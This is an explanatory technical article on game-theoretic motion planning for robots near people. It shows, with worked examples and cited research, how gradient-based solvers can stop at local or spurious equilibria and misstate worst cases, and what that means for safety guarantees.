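# Local minima in gradient-based game solving, and why they undermine safety guarantees for robots near people

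## What does a robot compute when it treats a person as a player in a game?

In game-theoretic motion planning, a robot chooses its movements by modelling the people around it as players in a game. Researchers have built such planners for automated cars, racing cars and drones. Each player has a cost, a number that its choices should keep small, and that cost can depend on what the other player does. A designer supplies a cost for the robot and an assumed cost for the person. A program called a solver then searches for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player could lower its cost by changing its own plan alone. The robot carries out its own plan and uses the other as its forecast of the person.

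In an older design, one module predicts what people will do and another plans around the prediction. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this design treats other drivers as moving obstacles that nothing can influence, which can make the robot far too cautious (the "frozen robot" problem) and in some cases unsafe. A game addresses this weakness by modeling how the robot and the drivers influence each other.

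Treating the person as a player also adds a new way to fail. Most fast solvers start from a guess, improve it in small steps and stop when no small step helps. If the costs have several local minima, the solver can stop at the wrong one. A robot alone in a room would then take a longer route, but a robot near a person would also forecast the person's movement wrongly, and may keep well clear of a place where the person never intended to go.

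### States, costs and values

Take one robot and one person. The state s holds whatever matters about the scene at one moment, usually the positions, headings and speeds of both. At each time step t the robot takes an action u (a steering angle and an acceleration, say), the person takes an action w, and the dynamics f turn the current state into the next one:

$$s^{t+1} = f(s^t, u^t, w^t)$$

If the dynamics contain no randomness, the starting state and the two sequences of actions fix the whole trajectory. The robot's cost adds a charge for every step to a charge for where things end up:

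$$J_R(u,w) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} j_R(s^t,u^t,w^t) + D_R(s^T)$$

*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) uses this form for robots such as a drone that flies near a worker. The person's cost, J_H, is built the same way from different terms. Some papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example of a cost, in a model of drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver's cost includes penalties for straying from a preferred speed or from the lane, steering or accelerating hard, following too closely, heading into a predicted conflict, and making contact.

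An open-loop plan fixes all the actions in advance. A feedback plan is a rule that picks each action from the current state, so it can respond when the other player does something unexpected.

The value function gives the total cost that a player can expect from a given state onwards if play continues by the solution under consideration. Writing u* and w* for the actions that the solution prescribes in state s at time t, the robot's value function satisfies

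$$V_R^t(s) = j_R(s,u^*,w^*) + V_R^{t+1}\big(f(s,u^*,w^*)\big), \qquad V_R^T(s) = D_R(s)$$

so one can fill it in backwards from the last step. Doing this for every state on a grid, and trying every action on a grid too, is dynamic programming. It compares all the options and has no trouble with separate valleys. Its trouble is size. In the highway scenes that Fisac and colleagues studied, the joint state of the two cars has eight dimensions, and 50 grid points per dimension would already mean about 39 trillion cells. They cut one version of the problem down to three quantities and a grid of 101 × 17 × 43, or roughly 74,000 cells. A planner that keeps the full dynamics and has to answer within a fraction of a second usually abandons the grid and follows derivatives.

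### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the plan that gives a player the lowest cost when the other player's plan stays fixed. For the robot,

$$BR_R(w) = \arg\min_u J_R(u,w)$$

and likewise for the person with J_H. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (u*, w*) in which each plan is a best response to the other:

$$J_R(u^*,w^*) \le J_R(u,w^*) \ \text{ for every } u, \qquad J_H(u^*,w^*) \le J_H(u^*,w) \ \text{ for every } w$$

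Neither player can lower its own cost by any change of its own plan alone. "Every" is a demanding word here, because it takes in plans that look nothing like u* or w*. A local Nash equilibrium asks for much less:

$$J_R(u^*,w^*) \le J_R(u,w^*) \ \text{ for } u \text{ near } u^*, \qquad J_H(u^*,w^*) \le J_H(u^*,w) \ \text{ for } w \text{ near } w^*$$

At a local equilibrium, neither player can do better by making a small change to its own plan. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) use this local definition in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* because they assume almost nothing about the shape of the cost functions. They add that a game may have one equilibrium, a continuum of them, or none.

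Derivatives can be used to test for a local Nash equilibrium. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) proves that at such an equilibrium, each player's gradient with respect to its own plan is zero and its cost does not curve downwards in any direction of that plan. If the gradients are zero and each player's cost curves strictly upwards in every such direction, the point is a local Nash equilibrium. Because the test uses only derivatives at the point itself, it cannot detect a much better plan on the far side of an obstacle.

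In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) show the difference between local and global equilibria with a car that has a narrow chance to overtake another. A local solver whose initial guess has the car following behind settles on an equilibrium without overtaking. A search over the other possibilities finds an equilibrium in which the car overtakes. They warn that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any global one.

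The Nash definition treats the players as moving at the same time. In a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, solution one player commits first and the other replies with a best response. With the robot as leader,

$$u^S = \arg\min_u J_R\big(u, BR_H(u)\big)$$

so the robot picks the plan whose expected reply suits it best. This is a strong assumption about the person, who has to know the robot's plan and accommodate it. When Fisac and colleagues added a term for the car's influence on the driver's reply, their simulated car in one merging scenario cut in before it had passed the other vehicle, and the two collided. They blame the assumption that a driver can foresee the car's planned trajectory and will make way for it in advance.

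A zero-sum game sets J_H = −J_R, so that one player's cost is the other's gain. Nobody thinks that pedestrians want to be hit. The zero-sum game is a device for asking how bad things could get, and the answer depends on who commits first:

$$\overline{V} = \inf_u \sup_w J_R(u,w), \qquad \underline{V} = \sup_w \inf_u J_R(u,w)$$

Read inf and sup as minimum and maximum. The upper value, on the left, is the lowest cost the robot can secure if it commits first and the person then replies as harmfully as possible. The lower value, on the right, is the cost if the person commits first, again as harmfully as possible, and the robot then gives its best reply. The upper value is never below the lower one, and the gap can be large. Suppose both players pick a spot on a line from −1 to 1, and the robot's cost is minus the distance between them. If a hostile person commits first, they pick the middle,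 and the robot can get a distance of 1 by going to either end, so the lower value is −1. If the robot commits first, the person picks the same spot, so the upper value is 0.

The two values are equal in some cases, for example when the cost is convex in the robot's plan and concave in the person's. Christie and Losey note that this condition fails for articulated robot arms and for the barrier-shaped costs that designers use to keep distance. They conclude that safety requires planning against the upper value, because the robot cannot see the person's choice in advance.

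### Two players going downhill

Gradient descent for a single player is simple: compute the slope of the cost, take a small step downhill, repeat. In a game each player does this on its own cost, and only with its own variables. With step size γ,

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \gamma\,\nabla_u J_R(u_k,w_k), \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k - \gamma\,\nabla_w J_H(u_k,w_k)$$

where k counts rounds of computation, not moments in the physical scene. A robot planner runs both lines in its own processor. The "person" who descends in the second line is a model, and the real person takes no part. The process can rest only at a stationary point, where both gradients are zero. (It need not come to rest at all, since each step by one player reshapes the surface under the other.)

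With convex costs, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. A cost is convex if the average of any two plans never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Encounters between moving bodies violate this condition. A robot can pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, but the average of those two plans runs into the pedestrian. Similarly, a car can cross a junction before or after another car, but the plan halfway between has both arriving together. The dynamics can also make a cost non-convex. A car's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so even a quadratic cost on position can be non-convex as a function of steering.

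Two trajectories are in the same homotopy class if one can be deformed into the other without passing through an obstacle or another agent. Passing on the left and passing on the right are in different classes, and a descent method that takes small steps will not switch between them because it would have to climb over a high-cost region. Khakpour and colleagues say that their game can have several equilibria with different passing orders, and that which one their solver reaches depends partly on the warm start (the initial guess).

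### A worked example: left or right

Two numbers are enough to show the whole problem. A person is about to pass through a gap and picks a side y, where positive means right and negative means left. Either side near 1 or −1 is comfortable, the middle is bad, and the person slightly prefers the left:

$$J_H(y) = (y^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,y$$

The robot picks x, and its cost is lowest when it takes the opposite side:

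$$J_R(x,y) = (x+y)^2$$

The person's cost here does not depend on the robot's action, which keeps the arithmetic short and makes the person's choice unambiguous. The robot's best response to any y is x = −y. The slope of the person's cost, 4y³ − 4y + 0.3, is zero at three values of y.

| y | Person's cost | Second derivative | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.036 | −0.305 | 8.87 | the lowest point, the true best choice |
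| 0.075 | 1.011 | −3.93 | the top of the hump between the sides |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | 7.06 | the bottom of the wrong valley |

The descent starts from y = 0.5 and x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. At y = 0.5 the person's slope is −1.2, so y moves to 0.62, and the robot's slope is 1, so x moves to −0.1. The next round gives y = 0.743 and x = −0.204. After four rounds y is 0.912, and it then rises slowly to 0.960 while x falls to −0.960.

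The answer passes every test available at that point. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020), which deals with players who each choose a single number, states the condition for a strict local Nash equilibrium as a zero slope and a positive second derivative for each player in its own variable. Here both slopes are zero and the second derivatives are 7.06 for the person and 2 for the robot, so the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. The robot's cost is 0, the lowest possible, and the predicted separation is 0.960 + 0.960 = 1.92.

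The person goes left, to y = −1.036, because their cost is about 0.6 lower there. The robot is at y = −0.960, so the actual separation is about 0.08, and the robot's cost is 3.98.

The solver failed because it started on the wrong side of the hump, not because it made an arithmetic mistake or stopped early. For small steps, any start above y ≈ 0.075 leads to the same wrong answer. If the starting guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, that happens about 47% of the time. A stronger preference for going left would not help much. The wrong valley disappears only when the coefficient, here 0.3, rises above 1.54, so it would remain even if the person cared five times as much.

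### Three errors that can look the same

In the example, the robot's solver fails to find the game's only Nash equilibrium, at y = −1.036 and x = 1.036. The person plays their part of it, but the robot computes something else. A better solver would have avoided this failure.

If the person has no preference between left and right, their cost is just (y² − 1)², and the game has two global Nash equilibria, one with the person at 1 and the robot at −1, and one with the sides exchanged. If the solver returns the one with the person on the right but the person goes left, the robot goes left too and the separation is zero, even though the solver's answer was correct. The robot cannot determine from the computation which equilibrium the person has in mind. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and describes it as long-standing.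 *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, in which an automated car can keep its speed, slow down or stop while a father and daughter decide whether to cross or wait. This game has three Nash equilibria: the car keeps going and the family waits, the car stops and the family crosses, or both randomise.

The final case restores the preference for the left and gives the robot a perfect solver. The robot finds the only equilibrium and moves to 1.036. The person, who is looking at a phone, drifts to the right and ends up at 0.960, so the separation is again about 0.08. This time the person does not play an equilibrium of the game that the robot solved. This case also includes a person who acts sensibly on a cost that the designer got wrong. In the street-crossing game, if the car keeps its speed because the family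 "should" wait and the family crosses anyway, the costs are 50 for the car and 100 for the family. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that such departures are normal, citing incomplete information, limited computation and bounded rationality among the reasons, and that modelling each source separately is hardly feasible when all are present at once.

Experimental evidence suggests that people can reach equilibria with a machine that adapts to them. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people moved a mouse or a finger to shrink an on-screen bar whose height showed their cost, while a machine used gradient descent to reduce its own cost. When the machine adapted slowly, the joint actions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fast, they matched the Stackelberg solution with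 the human as leader. This is encouraging, but the participants had two advantages that pedestrians lack: the costs in the main experiments were quadratic, with one minimum each, and the participants could watch their cost change as they moved.

The evidence from real roads is more modest. In cross-validation, the calibrated game of Khakpour and colleagues predicted drivers' positions with a mean error of 7.45 m when only the route was known. A variant in which each driver treats the others' paths as fixed was 0.33 m worse, so assuming that drivers anticipate each other does seem to help. But the remaining error is longer than a car. In the separate held-out test, about 90% of the squared error lay along the path, which makes it mainly an error of timing, and timing decides who goes first. The timing error arose partly because the recordings lacked the traffic-signal phases. Khakpour and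 colleagues present the equilibrium as a computing device and "not as a claim that drivers solve games".

An observer who saw only the three near misses could not tell which error caused which, but a better solver fixes only the case where the solver missed the equilibrium.

### What a safety guarantee has to cover

A low-cost outcome can still be unsafe. In the left-or-right example, the robot's cost (x + y)² is also zero when both go to the middle, where they collide. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) distinguishes values, which belong in the cost and can be traded against each other, from needs, which are hard constraints that must hold at all times. A guarantee concerns the constraints, and it has to look ahead, because a car speeding towards stopped traffic may already be unable to avoid a collision even though it has not hit anything yet.

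Let F be the set of failure states, such as those in which the bodies touch, and let 𝒲 be a stated set of things that the person might do. A safety guarantee is a proof that some robot policy π exists, and that the robot is using it, such that

$$s^t \notin F \quad \text{for every time } t \text{ and every human behaviour } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

Checking the equilibrium trajectory shows only that no failure occurs for the single behaviour w* that the solver predicted. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) covers a whole family of disturbances by letting an opponent choose the worst one, since a controller that avoids failure under the worst disturbance also avoids it under the milder ones. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) defines the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure for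 all time despite every admissible disturbance. Inside that set, none of the three errors can cause a failure as long as the robot follows the safe policy and the person's behaviour stays in 𝒲.

The result then depends heavily on 𝒲. Engineers call the stated conditions and behavioural assumptions the operational design domain. For example, in aircraft collision avoidance it includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Bajcsy and Fisac hold that an AI system should be able to keep people safe under "any conceivable human behavior", but they also report that the traditional, rigidly pessimistic choice of 𝒲 often makes machines overly conservative even in ordinary encounters.

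The left-or-right example shows the trade-off. Suppose both players must end up between −1.2 and 1.2, and are safe if they are at least 0.5 apart. If 𝒲 is that whole range, no choice of x is safe, so a guarantee would need another option, such as staying out of the gap. If the designer can show that people in this place always go left, 𝒲 runs from −1.2 to 0 and every x from 0.5 to 1.2 is safe. The solver's answer, x = −0.960, is safe only if the person ends up at −0.46 or further right.

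## Where does gradient descent stop in a game, and is it an equilibrium?

With a single cost, gradient descent converges to a local minimum under broad conditions. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) that this guarantee fails once several costs interact. The solver in the left-or-right example stopped at a local Nash equilibrium, but in other games the same procedure can settle at a point that one of the players would leave at once. It can also drift away from a true equilibrium, no matter how close to it the search begins, or circle without ever settling.

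### Two tests on one matrix

Away from the edges of what the players can do, the derivative test for a local Nash equilibrium reads, in symbols:

$$\nabla_u J_R = 0, \qquad \nabla_w J_H = 0, \qquad \nabla^2_{uu} J_R \succeq 0, \qquad \nabla^2_{ww} J_H \succeq 0$$

Here, ⪰ 0 means no downward curvature. The test guarantees a strict local Nash equilibrium if ⪰ 0 is replaced with ≻ 0, which means strictly upward curvature.

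Whether gradient descent will stay at such a point is a separate matter. To settle it, collect the second derivatives of both costs in one matrix, the game Jacobian:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla^2_{uu} J_R & \nabla^2_{uw} J_R \\ \nabla^2_{wu} J_H & \nabla^2_{ww} J_H \end{pmatrix}$$

Now start a small distance e away from a rest point. One round in which both players descend with step size γ changes that distance to roughly

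$$e_{k+1} \approx (I - \gamma G)\, e_k$$

If every eigenvalue of G has a positive real part and γ is small enough, the rest point is stable, and descent from any nearby point converges to it. If some eigenvalue has a negative real part, descent from almost every nearby point moves away from the rest point.

The Nash test uses only the diagonal blocks of G, which describe the curvature of each player's cost with respect to its own plan. The stability test uses the whole matrix. The off-diagonal blocks describe how the slope of each player's cost changes when the other player changes its plan. With a single player there are no off-diagonal blocks, so the two tests agree. In a game, a point can pass either test and fail the other.

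If each player chooses one number, G has four entries and the arithmetic is short:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{strict local Nash: } a>0,\ d>0, \qquad \text{stable: } a+d>0,\ ad-bc>0$$

So a rest point can be stable even when d is negative, which means the second player is at a local maximum of its own cost. For this to happen, a must be large enough, b and c must have opposite signs, and −bc must be large. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* explains this condition geometrically. When b and c have opposite signs, each player's movement changes the other's slope in a way that makes the pair rotate around the rest point, and this rotation helps stability. When b = c, the interaction can only hurt stability.

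### Which rest points attract?

Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how the two tests relate in three kinds of game: zero-sum, potential, and general-sum. In a potential game, both players' slopes come from one common function, as when the players share the same cost. General-sum games have no such restrictions, and they include most encounters between a robot and a person.

| Kind of game | Is every stable rest point a local Nash equilibrium? | Is every strict local Nash equilibrium stable? |
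|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |
| General-sum | No | No |

The answer is yes for zero-sum games because the off-diagonal blocks are opposite and cancel when we calculate whether a deviation grows or shrinks. Only the diagonal blocks remain, and at a strict local Nash equilibrium both shrink the deviation. For plans with several numbers, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* proves that this holds even if one player takes much larger steps than the other. The restriction to strict equilibria rarely matters, since in almost all games with smooth costs every local Nash equilibrium is strict.

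Gradient descent can fail to find a Nash equilibrium even in a potential game. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor and share the cost 0.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y², where x and y are their positions to the right or left of the centre line. Both staying in the centre is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by stepping aside alone. But if one steps a distance t to the left and the other steps the same distance to the right, the cost falls to −t². The eigenvalues of G at the centre are 3 and −1, so the centre is a saddle point, which gradient descent approaches along one direction and moves away from along another. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps almost surely avoids such a point. The starting points that lead to it have zero volume, so a random start almost surely misses them, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The result also holds when players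 have only noisy, unbiased estimates of their slopes.

In the corridor this is desirable, since nobody wants both parties in the centre. Letcher and colleagues use the even simpler shared cost xy to argue that an algorithm that always finds Nash equilibria would sometimes find undesirable ones, and that stability is the better goal. They extend the argument to stable points that are not Nash equilibria, where they say a player might gain at first by leaving but would lose once the other player reacted. Mazumdar and colleagues instead treat these points as artefacts of the algorithm, with questionable relevance to the game.

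The "later" in Letcher and colleagues' argument is only a later round of computation, so for a robot planner the disagreement depends on whether the reaction also happens in the real world. If the actual robot and person will adjust to each other in the same way, a stable non-Nash point may describe them well. If one of them has to commit first, it may not describe anything that will happen. Two small zero-sum games show both outcomes.

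### A worst case that is not the worst

Let the robot choose x to minimise the following cost, and let a hostile person choose y between −1 and 1 to maximise it:

$$f(x,y) = 1.5x^2 + 2xy + 0.5y^2$$

This is one member of a family that Mazumdar and colleagues use in their proof. The slope in x is 3x + 2y and the slope in y is 2x + y, and both are zero only at the origin. The maximiser's own cost is −f, so

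$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum a + d is 2 and ad − bc is −3 + 4 = 1. Both are positive (both eigenvalues equal 1), so the origin is stable. From x = 0 and y = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, y rises to 0.62 over the first five rounds and then falls. After 50 rounds, x and y are both within 0.04 of zero. The solver stops there and reports a worst case of f(0, 0) = 0.

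But with x held at 0, the cost is 0.5y², which is lowest at y = 0. The person is supposed to do as much harm as possible but is doing the least available, and moving to either end of the range would raise the cost to 0.5.

The robot's reply holds y at zero. When y moves away from zero, x moves towards its best response, −2y/3. At that value of x, the maximiser's slope 2x + y equals −y/3, which points back towards zero. If the robot commits to x = 0 before the person moves, x does not adjust to bring y back.

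If the robot commits first, the person picks whichever end of their range is worse for the robot, so the robot faces a cost of 1.5x² + 2|x| + 0.5. This is lowest at x = 0, which gives an upper value of 0.5. If the person commits first, the robot's best reply brings the cost down to −y²/6. This is highest at y = 0, which gives a lower value of 0. Gradient descent has therefore found the lower value, which applies only if the person must move first. The robot's action, x = 0, happens to be right for both orders of play, but the reported cost of 0 is wrong if the robot commits first. A designer who had decided that any cost up to 0.3 was safe would have passed this plan, even though the person could push the cost to 0.5.

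The true worst case is at x = 0 and y = ±1, where the slope in x is ±2, so neither running the descent for longer nor searching more carefully for points with zero slope would find it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) prove in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that a game's solutions can fail to be stationary points. They illustrate this with the function 0.2xy − cos y, whose solutions for a leading minimiser are at x = 0 and y = ±π, neither of which is stationary. The cause is the same as in the quadratic example: two very different replies are equally bad for the leader, and any move that improves the outcome under one makes it worse under the other. A robot that stands exactly between two escape routes is in a similar position.

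### A correct answer that fails the Nash test

Now change the signs and let y take any value:

$$f(x,y) = -0.5x^2 + 2xy - 1.5y^2, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The origin is again the only rest point, with a + d = 2 and ad − bc = 1, so the stability test gives the same result as for the previous game. This time the robot, the minimiser, can do better by moving. With y held at 0, its cost is −0.5x², which any move away from the origin lowers, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium.

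Suppose the robot does move, to x = 0.3. With y still at 0 the cost falls to −0.045. The person then replies with the most harmful y, which is 2x/3 = 0.2, and the cost rises to 0.015. In general, once the person has replied, the robot pays

$$\max_y f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{6}x^2$$

which is lowest at x = 0. For a robot that commits first, the origin is exactly right, and so is the reported worst case of 0.

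Jin and colleagues introduced the local minimax point to describe such solutions. Their argument is that the Nash definition belongs to games in which both players move at once, whereas many problems have a fixed order of play. (Their own examples come from machine learning, such as training a classifier against an attacker who sees it before choosing the noise.) A point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if, for every sufficiently small δ and all x and y within δ of it,

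$$f(x^*,y) \;\le\; f(x^*,y^*) \;\le\; \max_{|y'-y^*|\le h(\delta)} f(x,y')$$

where h(δ) is some radius that shrinks to zero along with δ. The left half says that the follower cannot do better nearby. The right half says that if the leader makes a small move, the follower has a small adjustment that leaves the leader no better off. The two radii may differ, because a small move by the leader can call for a somewhat larger reply.

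When each player chooses one number, there is again a test on second derivatives. A stationary point is a strict local minimax point if

$$f_{yy} < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{xx} - \frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}} > 0$$

The second expression is the curvature of the leader's cost after the follower has replied. In this game, f_yy is −3 and the expression equals −1 + 4/3 = 1/3, so the origin meets both conditions. In the earlier game, f_yy is +1, so the origin fails the first condition.

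Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so the new notion only adds candidates. For example, sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium, because wherever the slope is zero the curvature is the same for both players, while one needs a minimum and the other a maximum. But it has local minimax points at x + y = π/2, where the follower can always restore the sum after the leader moves. Local minimax points are not guaranteed to exist either, and Jin and colleagues give a function on a bounded domain that has none.

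Their test also changes how one should read some of the warnings in the literature. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* refers to stable rest points that are not Nash as "spurious attractors". Its example for players with two numbers each is

$$f = -x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 - 2y_1^2 - 6y_2^2 + b\,(2x_1y_1 + x_2y_2)$$

whose origin is stable when |b| exceeds √2. The leader's curvature after the reply is 2(b² − 2)/2 = b² − 2 in the first pair of coordinates and positive in the other, so the origin is a strict local minimax point for exactly the same values of b. It is spurious if the players move together and correct if x leads.

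Larger steps for the maximiser can steer gradient descent toward the useful kind of rest point. Making them τ times as large as the minimiser's multiplies the bottom row of G by τ. In the first game, a + d becomes 3 − τ, so the false worst case stops attracting once τ exceeds 3. In the second, it becomes 3τ − 1, so the correct answer attracts for every τ above 1/3. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, as τ goes to infinity, the stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate points where the maximiser's curvature is zero in some direction.

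This result is useful but has two limits. The theorem concerns an infinite ratio, and for any fixed ratio there are games in which the match fails. Also, the solver may not find a true solution even when a false one has been ruled out. In the first game with τ above 3, the range allowed for y contains no other rest point, so the solver keeps moving forever. Jin and colleagues also analyse a variant that maximises fully over y before each step in x. This variant avoids the endless circling and would have checked the ends of the range in the first game, but it requires a routine that can find the person's most harmful behaviour globally.

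### Play that never settles

In the simplest game that makes gradient descent circle, one player's cost is xy and the other's is −xy. The Nash equilibrium is the origin. Letcher and colleagues show that x² + y² never changes when the steps are infinitely small, and they compare this to the conservation of energy in mechanics. The players therefore circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. With real steps, they move slowly outward. At a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so after 100 rounds the players are about 64% further from the equilibrium than when they started.

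General-sum games allow more complicated motion. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating cycle, is the gradient dynamics of a two-player game. The Lorenz system, which is chaotic, arises from a three-player game. Neither behavior can occur when a single player runs gradient descent on a single function, because each small enough step lowers the function's value, so the player can never return to an earlier point.

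Letcher and colleagues propose a correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, that adds a term built from the rotating part of G. In the xy game it turns the circle into an inward spiral. It does not address false rest points, however. Applied with any positive weight to the quadratic game with the false worst case, the adjusted dynamics still converge to the origin. (Letcher and colleagues would not count that origin among the "stable fixed points" their method is designed to find, because their definition also requires the symmetric part of G to have no negative eigenvalue.)

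Cycling is the easier failure to detect because the slopes never reach zero. But a planner that must answer within a fixed time may stop after a set number of rounds and use whatever strategies the players have at that point.

### The linear-quadratic case

These difficulties can arise even when the costs are simple. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) studies one of the simplest dynamic games. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and each player's cost is quadratic. Each player uses a linear feedback plan, u = −Kz, where z is the state and K is a matrix to be tuned. Policy gradient is gradient descent on K.

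In these games, any point where all the players' gradients are zero is a global Nash equilibrium. If everyone else's K is fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent control problem, and earlier work had shown that a zero gradient in that problem implies a global optimum. The result holds even though the set of plans that keep the system stable is not convex, which makes the costs nonconvex in K.

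Gradient descent can still miss the equilibrium, because the equilibrium may be a saddle point of the joint dynamics. Mazumdar and colleagues measured how often this happens in games with two players, a two-component state and one control input per player, which gives four numbers to tune. For each setting of the cost and input parameters, they drew 1,000 random matrices for the state's dynamics, computed the equilibrium by another method, and checked the eigenvalues of G there. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. In two of these games, they started the players within 0.25 of the equilibrium. Both times the players moved away and ended in a repeating cycle, and their average plans over time did not approach the equilibrium either.

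The 25% is the peak of a sweep over artificial games, and one of the three sweeps found no failures, so it is weak evidence of how often a robot would meet the problem. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, reports a three-player linear-quadratic game in which policy gradient converges to the equilibrium from nearby starts. Zero-sum linear-quadratic games also avoid the problem, since their equilibria cannot be saddle points of the dynamics. But the counterexamples show that proving every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach one.

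The failure also comes from the algorithm, not the game. Mazumdar and colleagues found the equilibria by solving coupled Riccati equations, the matrix equations that characterise optimal feedback in linear-quadratic problems. A planner that solves those equations directly does not have policy gradient's saddle-point problem.

### Step sizes can choose the equilibrium

Even when descent converges to a genuine Nash equilibrium, its settings can affect which one it finds. Chasnov gives an example in which two players each pick a point on a circle. Each wants to be near a preferred spot and far from the other player:

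$$f_1 = -\cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1-\theta_2), \qquad f_2 = -1.5\cos(\theta_2-\tfrac{\pi}{8}) + \cos(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

The game has two stable Nash equilibria, at about (−1.06, 1.01) and (1.41, −0.33). Each player's cost has a single minimum in that player's own angle, so both equilibria are global and no local test could reject either. The players' costs work out to −0.97 and −1.70 at the first equilibrium and −0.32 and −1.29 at the second, so both would prefer the first.

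Chasnov ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points, with a fast learning rate of 0.171 and a slow one of 0.017. From the two starts he singles out, players with equal rates reached the better equilibrium. Unequal rates could change both the path and the equilibrium reached from the same start, and they moved the boundaries between the sets of starts that lead to each equilibrium. The faster player tends to reach a local minimum of its own objective and stay there while the slower one moves, much like a follower responding to a leader.

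He found the same effect in a small motion-planning problem. Four particles must each cross a circle to the opposite side, using little fuel and avoiding one another. All runs started from the plans that would be best if the particles ignored each other. Giving a different particle the slow rate led to a different equilibrium, with different paths.

For a robot near a person, this is the equilibrium selection problem. An engineer might change the step size to make the code run faster, and that change can alter the robot's forecast of where the person will go, even though the step size corresponds to nothing in the person's objective function.

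### Methods that stop only at local Nash equilibria

Several groups have designed algorithms for zero-sum games that avoid converging to rest points that are not equilibria. In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) introduced local symplectic surgery, a procedure with two update speeds that uses the game's second derivatives. Its only attracting points are local Nash equilibria, and it does not oscillate near them. They tested it on a toy game with several Nash equilibria and one rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, and on a small generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other.

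*Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar guarantee for a method that also converges linearly near the equilibrium, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. The paper extends the guarantee to problems with convex constraints, including constraints that tie the two players' choices together. Robots need such constraints because they have actuator limits and must keep their distance. The paper also presents a faster version, related to the Gauss–Newton method for least squares, but with a weaker convergence result. This version is guaranteed only to reach the neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, which false rest points can also satisfy.

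In the first quadratic game, these methods would report neither the false worst case of 0 nor the true one, because the game has no local Nash equilibrium in the allowed range. In the second, they would avoid the origin, even though it is the right answer for a robot that commits first. So whether "only local Nash" is the right target depends on the order of play. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) shows that local minimax points in quadratic games are in some sense equivalent to global ones, which is why the local solution in the second game is also the global one. The paper also finds that gradient algorithms often fail to converge to local minimax points in degenerate cases.

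This equivalence does not hold for costs with several valleys. Take the zero-sum game f = x² − J_H(y), where J_H is the person's cost from the left-or-right example and the person now maximises f. It has strict local Nash equilibria at y = 0.960 and y = −1.036, both with x = 0. Even a method that stops only at local Nash equilibria can stop at the first and report a worst case of −0.294, although the person could raise the cost to 0.305 by going to the other side. Detecting this error requires comparing the costs at the two points, but a local method that has reached one does not search for the other.

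## How do robot planners end up with a local solution?

Most robot planners replace the plain gradient descent of the previous section with faster methods that also use second derivatives. Some of these methods avoid the drifting and circling that affect gradient descent in games. But nearly all these planners start from a guessed trajectory and improve it using derivatives at that trajectory, so they can still miss a better plan on the far side of an obstacle.

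| Solver | One round of computation | Gradient descent? | What it returns when it converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative linear-quadratic games | Solve a simplified game built around the current trajectory | No | Feedback plans close to a local Nash equilibrium |
| ALGAMES | Take a Newton step on all players' optimality conditions together | No | Open-loop plans that meet the first-order conditions |
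| Iterated best response | Optimise one player's plan with the other's fixed, then swap | Only if the inner optimiser uses it | Plans that are best responses to each other, usually only locally |
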